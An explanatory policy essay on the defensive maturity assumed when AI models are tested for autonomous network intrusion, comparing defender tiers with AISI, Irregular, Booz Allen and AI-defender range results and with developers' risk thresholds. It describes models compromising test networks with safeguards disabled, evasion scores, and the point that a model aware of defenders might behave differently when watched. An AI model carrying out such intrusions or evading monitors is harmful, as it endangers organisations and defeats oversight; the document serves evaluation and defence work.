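# Choosing the defensive maturity level assumed in AI cyber assessments

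## What is defensive maturity, and why must an AI cyber assessment assume a level of it?

Defensive maturity is how well an organisation can resist an intrusion, notice it, respond to it and recover from it. Governments and standards bodies publish scales for measuring it so that organisations can set targets and regulators can check them. It also matters to AI policy now, because AI developers and government institutes test whether AI models can break into computer networks. Every test network has some level of defence, so anyone who applies the result to the wider world assumes that real organisations resemble that network.

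Suppose an AI agent attempts the same intrusion against two targets, each time starting with a working password for one employee's account. If nobody intervenes, it takes six hours to log in, list the other machines on the network, find an administrator's password in a file on a shared drive, copy the customer records and start encrypting the servers. The first target is a 12-person accounting firm. Its computers log the unusual login and the burst of connections that follows, but nobody reads the logs, and the staff discover the intrusion on Monday morning when their files won't open. The second target is a bank with a security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or hired team that monitors alerts and responds to them. Twenty minutes after the login, software on the employee's laptop flags the network scan. Ten minutes later, an analyst disconnects the laptop and disables the account, before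 the agent has reached any other machine or any customer records.

The agent was equally skilled both times, but it could break into the firm and not the bank. The claim "the model can break in" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the defence.

Because outcomes vary from one attempt to the next, a useful measure is the tier success rate, which is the share of attempts by a given attacker that succeed against organisations at one level of defence. In a hypothetical example, if the agent succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts on firms like the first and in 3 of 100 on banks like the second, the same model will score 80% on a test network built like the firm's, 3% on one built like the bank's, and 41.5% on an even mixture of the two. An assessor who wants a single overall figure has to decide how much each level of defence counts in the mixture. This step, known as weighting,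 can be based on the number of organisations, the number of attempts or the losses at each level.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in an environment with no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for triggering alerts. The researchers said they therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

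A wrong assumption about defence is also harder to correct for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can neither withdraw the model nor enforce its safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can tighten access if defences turn out weaker than it assumed.

### The four components of a defence

Hardening, detection, response and recovery act at different points of an intrusion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024) divides security work into six functions, and four of them, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, correspond to these defences. The other two, Govern and Identify, cover strategy and an organisation's knowledge of its own assets and risks. They affect an intruder only through the other four.

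Hardening means measures that make an attacker's step fail even if nobody notices it, such as installing patches promptly, requiring a second login factor, removing unused services, and tightly limiting administrator accounts. Some of these measures work against initial access, the attacker's first foothold inside a target network, and the rest work afterwards. In the example, a second login factor might have kept the agent out, and keeping an administrator's password off the shared drive would have made the next step harder.

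Detection requires a record of network activity and a person or program to interpret it. Much of it now relies on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that records activity, flags suspicious behaviour and can block it. Traditional antivirus looks mainly for known malicious files, so it may miss an agent that uses a real password and ordinary system commands. Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its detection. It was twenty minutes at the bank and a weekend at the accounting firm.

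Response is what the defenders do next: isolate a machine, disable an account, shut a connection. It works against a clock. The defenders contain the intrusion in time only if

dwell time + response time < the attacker's time from entry to goal.

The bank's analysts took thirty minutes, while the attacker needed six hours. An agent that needed fifteen minutes would have beaten the same analysts. Speed and stealth may therefore decide whether an attack succeeds when defenders are monitoring the network, but otherwise they help the attacker little.

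Recovery restores systems and data after an intruder has succeeded, so it doesn't change the tier success rate, but it greatly affects the loss. Tested backups that the intruder can't reach might limit the accounting firm's loss to two days of work when it might otherwise have lost its business, though no backup undoes the theft of customer records. A count of successful intrusions doesn't reflect recovery, so anyone who uses that count to estimate harm has to account for recovery separately.

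Assessors can rarely attack real companies, so they usually use a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks and defences. Whoever builds the range decides which of the four components it contains.

### Four defender tiers

The working scale below does not come from a standards body. It groups organisations by facts that an outsider with access could check, because an organisation's own description of its security is weak evidence.

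| Tier | Definition | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | Patching is irregular and nobody looks at security logs or alerts. | A scan finds serious flaws long after the vendor released a fix. Nobody can say who last read an alert. |
| Basic | Routine patching, access control and antivirus are in place, but alerts are not watched. | Critical fixes arrive within 14 days. Cloud accounts need a second login factor. Antivirus runs on every computer. No one has the job of reading alerts. |
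| Hardened | Systems are configured to resist intrusion and machines carry automated protection, but no team is watching. | Machines match a written secure configuration. EDR runs on them and blocks as well as records. There is no duty roster. |
| Staffed | A hardened network with a team that detects and responds to intrusions around the clock. | A roster or contract covers nights and weekends. A test alert at 3 a.m. brings a human reply, from someone with authority to disconnect a machine. |

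The 14-day limit follows *Cyber Essentials* (2026), a baseline certificate from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The other thresholds are judgements, and an assessor could reasonably set them a little higher or lower.

A single maturity scale misplaces some organisations. A firm with old servers that share one administrator password may buy round-the-clock monitoring from a contractor, while a careful engineering company with well-configured machines may have nobody watching. The first firm may do better against a slow, noisy intruder, but the engineering company will probably do better against one that finishes in ten minutes. An assessor should record the first firm's poor configuration and constant monitoring separately and leave its tier blank.

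Defences also vary within an organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, notes in its guide for assessors that attackers often exploit online services that the owner has forgotten or never knew about. A bank in the staffed tier can still own an unmonitored server. The tiers also don't account for how well an organisation recovers, so two organisations in the same tier may suffer very different losses from the same intrusion.

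### How the tiers relate to established scales

The official scales set the boundaries between levels differently because their issuing bodies built them for other purposes. An assessor needs to know what each scale measures, and whether a good rating reflects working defences or documents about them.

NIST's four tiers (Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive) describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages cyber risk. They have little in common with the defender tiers beyond the name. At Tier 1, an organisation handles risk case by case. By Tier 3, management has formally approved its risk practices and written them into policy, and staff follow them consistently. Much of this is visible only in documents, and NIST calls its tier descriptions a "notional illustration" and attaches no technical test to them. A Tier 3 rating therefore doesn't show whether an organisation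 has a SOC, though it may well have one.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, sorts organisations into three Implementation Groups. Its *Guide to Implementation Groups (IG)* (2024) lists the factors used, which include size, complexity, types of data, resources and threats. Group 1, typically small and medium-sized enterprises with little security expertise, should carry out 56 safeguards that CIS calls "essential cyber hygiene". Group 2 adds 74 safeguards and Group 3 another 23, for a total of 153. CIS notes that Group 3 enterprises commonly employ specialists. An auditor could check the safeguards one by one, but membership of a group reflects an organisation's needs and resources, so a large hospital that has carried out half of its safeguards still belongs in Group 3.

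Cyber Essentials comes closer to measuring defence itself. The NCSC requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. Organisations must install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days and use a second login factor for cloud services. None of the controls requires them to read logs or prepare for an incident, and the NCSC recommends backups but does not require them. The certificate's requirements therefore match the basic tier almost exactly, though certified organisations may exceed them. The requirements concern the actual state of machines, but applicants report that state themselves, and the certifying body might not ask for evidence. A certificate can also cover only a separately managed part of the organisation.

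Australia's Essential Eight is the scale most directly useful for AI assessments, because each level above zero is defined by the kind of attack it should withstand. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), last updated in November 2023, Level One covers attackers who use widely available tools against any victim they can find. Level Two covers attackers who invest more time in a target and can get around weak second-factor logins. Level Three covers attackers who rely much less on public tools, exploit gaps such as inadequate logging, and cover their tracks. An assessor could place an AI agent on the same scale according to its capabilities. The agency describes the eight strategies as a minimum set of preventative measures and warns that Level Three will not stop an attacker willing to spend enough time, money and effort. Reaching Level Three also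 does not establish that an organisation has a team watching for attacks around the clock.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide grades the evidence for each control by how directly it shows that the control works. A simulated attempt to defeat the control is excellent evidence, inspection of the live system's settings is good, a screenshot or report of those settings is fair, and a policy document or verbal assurance is poor. One ineffective control is enough to deny an organisation the level it claims. The same four grades could also be used to judge any claim about an organisation's defender tier.

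The agency is retiring this scale, partly because organisations seemed to slip backwards when their security had not changed. This happened because the agency kept adding new attack methods to the existing levels, as iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reported in June 2026. A maturity level is therefore ambiguous without a date. The replacement, ASD Essentials, appeared in October 2026 and has no single overall score. According to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, organisations will report effectiveness ratings for each area, backed by evidence such as independent testing. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) instead describes separate maturity ratings for each area. Both frameworks remain in use for now, and Australian government agencies will be assessed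 against both next year.

The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, which covers organisations that run the UK's essential services, is the best guide to the line between the hardened and staffed levels. It consists of 41 outcomes, each of which an assessor judges achieved, not achieved or, in some cases, partially achieved. Several concern the people who do the monitoring. An organisation that monitors its logs infrequently fails the outcome on alerts, one that monitors them at regular intervals can partially achieve it, and fully achieving it requires continuous monitoring in near real time. An organisation fails another outcome if it has no monitoring staff or if its staff are overwhelmed by alerts. The NCSC designed the framework to discourage box-ticking and leaves the verdict to expert judgement. But organisations may assess themselves, and the reliability of a self-assessment depends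 on the evidence behind it.

### What an assessment should state

Two assessors can use the same tier name, such as "hardened", and have different networks in mind. Readers can tell which defenses a result applies to only if the assessment also states six conditions.

- Hardening: which secure configuration the machines follow, how far the network restricts administrator accounts, and which weaknesses the builders planted on purpose.
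- Patch date: the day up to which the systems have every available fix, and the day of the test. The gap matters more as attackers speed up. In NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI*, the country's cybersecurity agency warns that frontier AI is cutting the time to exploit a flaw "from days to hours". An organisation can meet a 14-day deadline and still spend most of a fortnight exposed to a working attack.
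- Detection tools: which products run, on which machines, and whether they block suspicious activity or only record it.
- Human response: whether anyone watches, at what hours, how quickly they act, what they have authority to shut down, and whether they knew that a test was under way.
- Starting access: whether the attacker begins on the open internet, with a stolen password, or already inside on a machine that the testers handed over. A success from inside is no evidence that the attacker could have got in.
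- The cost of an alert: whether tripping one costs the attacker nothing, lowers its score, loses it an account or a machine, or ends the attempt.

The last condition can reverse what the others appear to show. Suppose a range has EDR on every machine, but the EDR only records activity and doesn't block it, there are no analysts, and alerts have no consequences. The network would look hardened in a software inventory, but the EDR would not hinder an attacker.

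## What defences do the test networks contain?

In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) main intrusion tests, nobody monitors the network. Its first test networks had almost no defences, but in 2026 it built one with a hardened configuration and automated protection. Private companies have tested models on individual products and on a network fitted with sensors, and one group of researchers had AI agents run the defence.

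### Ranges without defences

Before it built ranges, AISI adapted public capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player finds a weakness in a system and retrieves hidden text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults of such exercises, and described a move to custom ranges, first with realistic networks and later with defensive tooling.

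One of the test networks, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first survey of the network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A second test network, Cooling Tower, adds operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial ones.

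A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten runs each, chance could explain the difference between 3 and 6, though the first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest that the newer checkpoint is more capable.

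AISI concluded from the April result only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. In May AISI called the same networks "undefended", and in July it still listed active defenders, defensive tooling and alert penalties as missing from its ranges. Both ranges therefore belong in the unmonitored tier.

Even for that tier, 6 in 10 is a poor estimate of the success rate. AISI's builders arranged the weaknesses into a chain, so a complete route to the goal certainly existed. A neglected small firm probably has a route too, and may have several, but this isn't guaranteed. The runs also began after initial access, so they exclude attacks that would have failed to gain that access. The rate also depends on how much computing the attacker uses. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model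 reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

AISI expected that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the strongest models. In April, it said it would build hardened and defended ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

### Zero Energy, a hardened range with no team

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise.

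Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives the fullest account of the controls. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained set of them, so an intruder who controls one forest doesn't automatically control the others. Users log in through single sign-on. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and the machines run endpoint protection. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relaying another outlet's summary, adds that the NCSC's reviewers found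 no complete route to the objective.

Each model started on a separate machine with a network connection but no login for the company's systems. It had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research domain's administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI told the models only their objective and gave them no internet access.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
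|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The older model's failure shows that the range was not trivially easy. The successes show that the two Astra models could beat this network reliably, but they don't establish a success rate across hardened organisations, because all the runs took place on one network.

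AISI lists many caveats. Some test conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-run hardened network, while others made it harder by removing weaknesses that real networks have.

The starting position probably matters most. AISI had meant the models to break into external hosts first and work inwards. A mistake in the router's configuration let them reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, including the domain controllers that manage every account. A model thus "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur). AISI therefore tested what the models could do from inside, and the result is no evidence that they could have got past the external hosts. The error doesn't make the range unrealistic, because real hardened networks contain such mistakes too.

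AISI also switched off Windows virtualisation-based security, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the operating system. It did so because the feature worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The models had to recover a login secret, so switching the feature off may well have helped them. Measuring how much it helped would require repeating the runs with the feature on.

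The software was also out of date. Help Net Security reports a patch baseline from before September 2026, and Diario TI dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, so the systems were at least ten weeks behind. Microsoft releases fixes every month, and Cyber Essentials sets a 14-day deadline for installing them. On patching alone, the network, which AISI calls hardened, would almost certainly have failed to qualify for the basic tier on the day of the test. The delay helped the models only if they used flaws that later patches had fixed.

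In other respects Zero Energy was harder to attack than a typical company, because it was small and had no real users to make mistakes and no old, half-forgotten systems. It ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI notes is unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud identity providers, managed services and cloud-based security tools. Cloud services could make a company harder to attack, because a provider may patch faster and see more attacks than its customer would, but they could also make it easier, because each service adds something else that could be misconfigured.

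AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the refusals and filters that OpenAI applies to its public versions. A criminal who uses a public version therefore faces obstacles that the test left out, whatever the victim's defences.

Finally, Zero Energy had no SOC and no incident response by humans or machines. Its endpoint protection could act automatically, but no one would follow up an alert. Even the fastest run lasted more than five hours, while the bank's analysts in the earlier example needed thirty minutes to contain an intrusion. If the models' activity had set off an alert early on, a competent team would have had ample time to respond, though a firm that checks its alerts once each morning might not have. However, the models had no reason to hurry or stay quiet in these runs, and a model that knew defenders were looking for it might behave quite differently.

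AISI regards its findings as a lower bound, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the models' performance. That bound applies only to this range, because the models could do worse against real hardened organisations, which may have newer patches and fewer mistakes in their routers.

### The NCSC's reading of Zero Energy

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, gave the agency's response in a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can now break into every hardened organisation and offers no evidence that a model could escape a competent SOC. Both limits follow from the design of the range.

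Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Given the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British enterprise networks on their own. The NCSC sees many networks and incidents, so this judgement is informed, but Haigh did not estimate the share.

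The reasoning is that a model which beats a well-configured network should also beat a worse one. This holds if the real network is weaker in every respect that matters to the attack. The inference is less reliable for a company that has sloppier administrator accounts than Zero Energy but better defences elsewhere, such as Credential Guard, current patches and a router without the fatal mistake. It applies much better to an unmonitored firm, provided that the attacker can get in.

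Haigh's advice covers detection and response as well as hardening. He asked organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet, fix flaws there within hours, monitor continuously, and prepare to isolate and recover systems. He conceded that none of this was new. According to Diario TI, he also said that such attacks would be detectable, but warned that detection would help only if defenders reacted in time, a claim that Zero Energy does not test.

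### Why a difficult challenge is not a defended organisation

Other tests sort their targets by difficulty, but the hardest targets aren't necessarily the best defended. AISI's capture-the-flag tasks run from beginner to expert level, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert ones. These levels describe how hard the puzzles are and don't correspond to kinds of organisation.

Irregular is a company that tests AI models on offensive security tasks, using real products as targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three test suites that it ran with OpenAI. The largest, FrontierCyber, contains 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The challenges have no planted flaws or prepared routes, and testers can verify whether a model has met each one's security objective. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any labelled Elite.

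The labels record how hard Irregular predicted each challenge would be, and these predictions were not especially accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about the same share of challenges at each level (14% of Easy, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard). GPT-6 Astra did best on Easy (63%), but did better on Hard (39%) than on Medium (30%).

Even if the predictions were perfect, these groups would not be defender tiers, because each challenge concerns one product and any organisation might use that product. An accounting firm that never reads its logs may own a phone that no model can break into, and a bank with a round-the-clock SOC may run a database with an undiscovered flaw. If an attacker exploits that flaw, the outcome depends on things outside the product, such as whether the database server can reach anything valuable and whether anyone notices it behaving strangely.

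The testers' settings matter even on a single product. GPT-6 Astra found an unknown flaw in a common browser, but the challenge ran without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised page. Irregular says that the flaw alone would not fully compromise a browser with ordinary settings. The model also found an unknown flaw in the latest release of a widely used database system. That finding bears more directly on the tiers, because patching promptly doesn't fix a flaw the vendor doesn't know about. Against such an attack, the basic tier loses much of its advantage over the unmonitored one, and the defender has to rely on limiting what the intruder can reach and on noticing the intrusion.

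Irregular concludes that the capabilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The same model solved AISI's hardened network in all 11 completed runs. These findings are compatible because Irregular tested mostly single products, while AISI tested a network of many machines, where an attacker can combine several smaller weaknesses. But a reader who saw only the word "hardened" would think the findings contradict each other. OpenAI uses the same word in its definition of Critical cyber capability.

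The other two suites are CyScenarioBench, which has ten long, multi-stage operations, and the Atomic Challenges, which has 22 shorter tasks in network attack, vulnerability research and evasion. On CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On the Atomic Challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in network attack and vulnerability research, but scored 52% in evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

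Evasion is the skill that matters most against a staffed network, and scores for it barely changed while the other scores rose, some of them steeply. This is a weak reason to doubt that models get better at avoiding notice as they get better at breaking in, because the whole suite has only 22 tasks and Irregular's article does not describe the detection tools the models had to evade. Irregular also has a commercial interest in working with AI developers, and it thanks OpenAI in the article for its commitment to testing.

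### Sensors, and defenders that act

The American government contractor Booz Allen regularly ranks AI models in its *Cyber Weapon Index*, which covered 30 models as of 28 October 2026. Each model's score is the average of two measures, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for progress through a complete intrusion, from initial access to full administrative control of the network. Booz Allen tests the intrusion with and without starting credentials. Each model controls an attacking machine without a prepared menu of tools. Claude Opus 5 ranked first and took full control of the test network in every attempt.

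The network contains intrusion-detection sensors and keeps host and security logs. Booz Allen describes these as a way of verifying what the models achieved and does not say that anybody responds to them during an attack, so they don't establish that the network represents a monitored organisation. Because the index page also omits the patch level and the number of runs, the result can't be placed in a tier with any confidence.

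The intrusion score is not a success rate either. Claude Opus 5, an American model, reached the final objective every time, yet the highest score for an American model is 86. Some models rank lower because they refused to attack, as Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 did where Booz Allen had no privileged account with the provider. A low rank may therefore reflect the developer's restrictions rather than the strength of the network. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that users can run on their own computers, scored 70. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from a ranking that draws attention to the threat.

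Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment with a defender that fights back, described in *Synthetic APTs*. They mainly asked whether investigators can still tell who is behind an attack when AI agents imitate the habits of known state hacking groups. They placed an AI defender in every run to make the imitation realistic.

The defender started thirty minutes before the attacker and used that time to change passwords, tighten firewall rules and review the configuration of services. It then read alerts and logs from Wazuh, a security monitoring platform, and Velociraptor, a tool for inspecting and managing machines. When it detected an intrusion, it could block a network address, lock an account or isolate a service. Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker in every run, imitating five groups. The defender was the same model in some runs and alias2-mini, a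 smaller specialised model, in others. A run counted as a compromise if the attacker gained control of the whole domain or spread to at least three machines.

Ten of the 20 experiments ran on a range that simulates a business, and the attackers won all of them, taking over between 2 and 12 machines each time. The other ten ran on a range that simulates a military network, and all ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The result did not depend on which group the attacker imitated or which model defended. In eight of the business runs, the attackers gained control of Velociraptor, which has authority over every machine. A product with that authority needs its own protection, and an assessor who records only that it is present will overrate the network's defences.

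The AI attackers might have failed on the military range even without an active defender, because they had little time. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, an attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military-grade range completely, and about 4 hours for a business one. The attackers in the new experiments had roughly five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues reply that longer sessions would have changed nothing, since the attackers had run out of workable paths and were repeating the same scans well before the end. Their threshold for a compromise was also lower than complete control, so the 48 hours overstates the time needed. Still, all 20 experiments included an AI defender, so the researchers cannot separate its effect from that of the network's layout. The earlier study compared attacks with and without AI defenders, and found that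 the defenders cut the attackers' success rate by between 0 and 55%.

This is part of a staffed tier, since the defender has authority to act and runs continuously. But thirty minutes of preparation isn't enough to harden a network, and although an AI agent may respond faster than SOC analysts who have worked on the same systems for years, it may also miss things they would find suspicious. The sample is also small. The 20 runs cover two ranges, five imitated groups and two defenders, or about one run per combination. Alias Robotics, which employs several of the researchers, develops both the agents and alias2-mini, and CYBER RANGES, which employs another author, supplied the networks. Both companies could gain customers from the work.

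### The tests by tier

The table applies the six conditions from the previous section to each test. A dash means the test's public summary does not mention that condition.

| | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Zero Energy | FrontierCyber | Cyber Weapon Index | Ranges with AI defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest tier | Unmonitored | Hardened, with gaps | None, since targets are single products | Unclear | Staffed, in part |
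| Hardening | Weak, with planted weaknesses | Separate forests, dedicated administrator workstation, signed or encrypted traffic; Credential Guard off; nothing planted | Real products; nothing planted; at least one protection off | – | Existing set-up plus 30 minutes of changes by the defender |
| Patch date | – | Before September 2026; GPT-6.2 Astra tested 10–13 November | Current products | – | – |
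| Detection tools | None | Automated endpoint protection | – | Sensors and logs, used to verify results | Wazuh and Velociraptor |
| Human response | None | None | – | – | None; an AI agent responds |
| Starting access | Inside the network | Internal services within reach by mistake, no login | Differs by challenge | With and without credentials | A supplied entry point |
| Cost of an alert | None | Nothing beyond automatic blocking | – | – | Possible loss of a connection, account or service |

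The evidence is strongest for the unmonitored tier, which has two ranges and repeated successes by more than one model. None of the five columns describes the basic tier. The Last Ones has too few defences for that tier, and Zero Energy exceeds it in almost every respect except patching. An assessor who needs a figure for the basic tier therefore has to interpolate between the two networks. This is reasonable for GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat the harder network every time, but it gives little guidance for a model that beats only the easier one.

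The evidence for the hardened tier comes from one network and three OpenAI models, though AISI expects to test other developers' models. There is even less evidence for the staffed tier. The runs with AI defenders involved no human SOC, and they used an attacker that had completed, on average, only half the steps of The Last Ones in April. The table doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would fare against a team that could disconnect it.

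Initial access is a gap across the tiers. AISI's models began inside the network, by design or by mistake, and the AI attackers received an entry point. Booz Allen includes initial access in its score but doesn't report a separate success rate for it. Mathur reports that AISI plans stronger network isolation for the next version of Zero Energy and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. That would measure how much effort an attacker needs to gain the first foothold. To measure what a SOC adds, testers would need to run the same model on the same network with and without a team on duty, and cut a detected model off from the machine or account it was using.

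## What does “hardened” mean in developers' risk thresholds?

AI developers also choose a level of defence when they write risk thresholds, which describe the capabilities at which they commit to stronger safeguards or to halting work on a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the phrases "reasonably hardened targets" and "hardened targets" in its cybersecurity thresholds but defines neither. A model can reach the High threshold by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and the Critical threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

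The difference matters because OpenAI needs safeguards for a High model before releasing it, but for a Critical model it needs them during development too. It has promised to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model beats a well-configured network that nobody is monitoring, whether OpenAI may keep training it could therefore depend on what "hardened" means.

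### The wording of the thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) quotes the thresholds of six member companies as they stood in January 2026. The Forum is an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Anthropic rewrote its policy the following month, so the table gives its earlier wording.

The table also covers OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, "including on critical systems".

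| Developer and threshold | Wording about the target | Tier implied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "reasonably hardened targets", or "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Basic or hardened; none for vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, Critical | "many hardened real-world critical systems", or "hardened targets" | Hardened or staffed |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", for example fully patched and with a second login factor | Basic by the examples, possibly staffed by "best practice" |
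| Meta, Cyber 2 | Popular current software that follows security best practice | None, since the target is a product |
| Microsoft, Critical | "hardened targets", or "major vulnerabilities" | Hardened or staffed; none for vulnerabilities |
| Amazon | "new, high-value vulnerabilities" | No target named |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" | No target named, though "hard-to-detect" suggests monitoring |
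| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | "high impact cyber attacks" | No target named |
| OpenAI, definition of cyber offence for the EU Code | "critical systems", as an example | No level of defence named |

Meta's Cyber 1 has the most concrete target. It is an outcome threshold, which describes what an attack achieves, so Meta had to describe the victim. The other five companies mostly describe what the model can do, which doesn't require a description of the victim. Meta's wording is still ambiguous, because its two examples, full patching and a second login factor, belong to the basic tier, while best practice for a large company would normally also include a security operations center (SOC). One tester could build a network with only the basic defenses, another could add a staffed SOC, and both could reasonably claim to be testing Cyber 1.

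"Hardened" usually describes how a system is configured, which suggests the hardened tier and leaves open whether anyone is monitoring the system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the meaning less clear. Its Tiers 2 and 3 for cyber offence repeat the High and Critical wording and add examples. The examples for Tier 2, the "reasonably hardened" level, include long-running stealthy campaigns and avoiding discovery, skills that matter only if people or software are looking for intruders. Tier 2 therefore seems to assume monitoring that Tier 3 doesn't mention.

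The two OpenAI frameworks also use the same words to describe targets, but they cover very different amounts of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack on one weakly defended company might cause losses that reach the lower threshold, so a level of defence that suits one framework may not suit the other.

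Thresholds that name no target still depend on assumptions about targets. Google DeepMind's threshold, for example, concerns "additional expected harm at severe scale". To estimate expected harm, an assessor has to decide which organisations the attacks would reach and how well those organisations would resist. The assessor therefore still chooses a tier, but readers of the threshold can't see which one.

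Companies describe the attacker more carefully than the defender. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft distinguishes low-skilled attackers from well-resourced experts. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends a baseline for the attacker, which is whether the model performs a task significantly better than other available resources. It proposes no equivalent baseline for the defender. It advises developers to state the assumptions behind their threat models, and its examples include the attacker's tools, skills and intentions and the vulnerabilities in scope, but not the victim's defences.

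The Forum reports "limited consensus" on what counts as security best practice and suggests that developers may need to agree on what "state of the art" security means. It also notes that cyber ranges may be unrealistic because they lack defenders. Yet its list of capabilities to test includes autonomous attacks on "a hardened target" without describing one. Its report draws on discussions among experts from its member companies, so the companies that wrote these thresholds evidently know that they haven't settled the terms.

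### Hardened products and hardened organisations

A vendor hardens a product, such as a browser, by building in obstacles to attack, including a sandbox and checks that stop a program from writing to parts of memory it shouldn't touch. Everyone who runs the same version with the default settings gets the same obstacles, so an attack that succeeds in a laboratory may work on millions of machines until the vendor fixes the flaw. An organisation's defence also depends on its own staff, who configure the products, hand out accounts, separate parts of the network and, in the staffed tier, watch for intruders.

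The accounting firm and the bank from the first section may well use the same browser. Suppose that an agent's browser exploit gives it a foothold in 90% of attempts at either one. From there it reaches the customer records 90% of the time at the firm and 5% of the time at the bank. The tier success rates are then

firm: 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

bank: 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%

A test of the browser measures only the 0.90 that the two have in common. That number matters to every tier, but the difference between the firm and the bank comes entirely from the other factor.

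Flaws in an operating system usually matter later in an intrusion. An attacker who already has an ordinary user's rights on a machine can use such a flaw to take full control of it, and may then be able to switch off its EDR. This probably hurts the hardened tier most, because that tier relies on automated protection. In the staffed tier, an analyst might notice that a laptop had stopped reporting.

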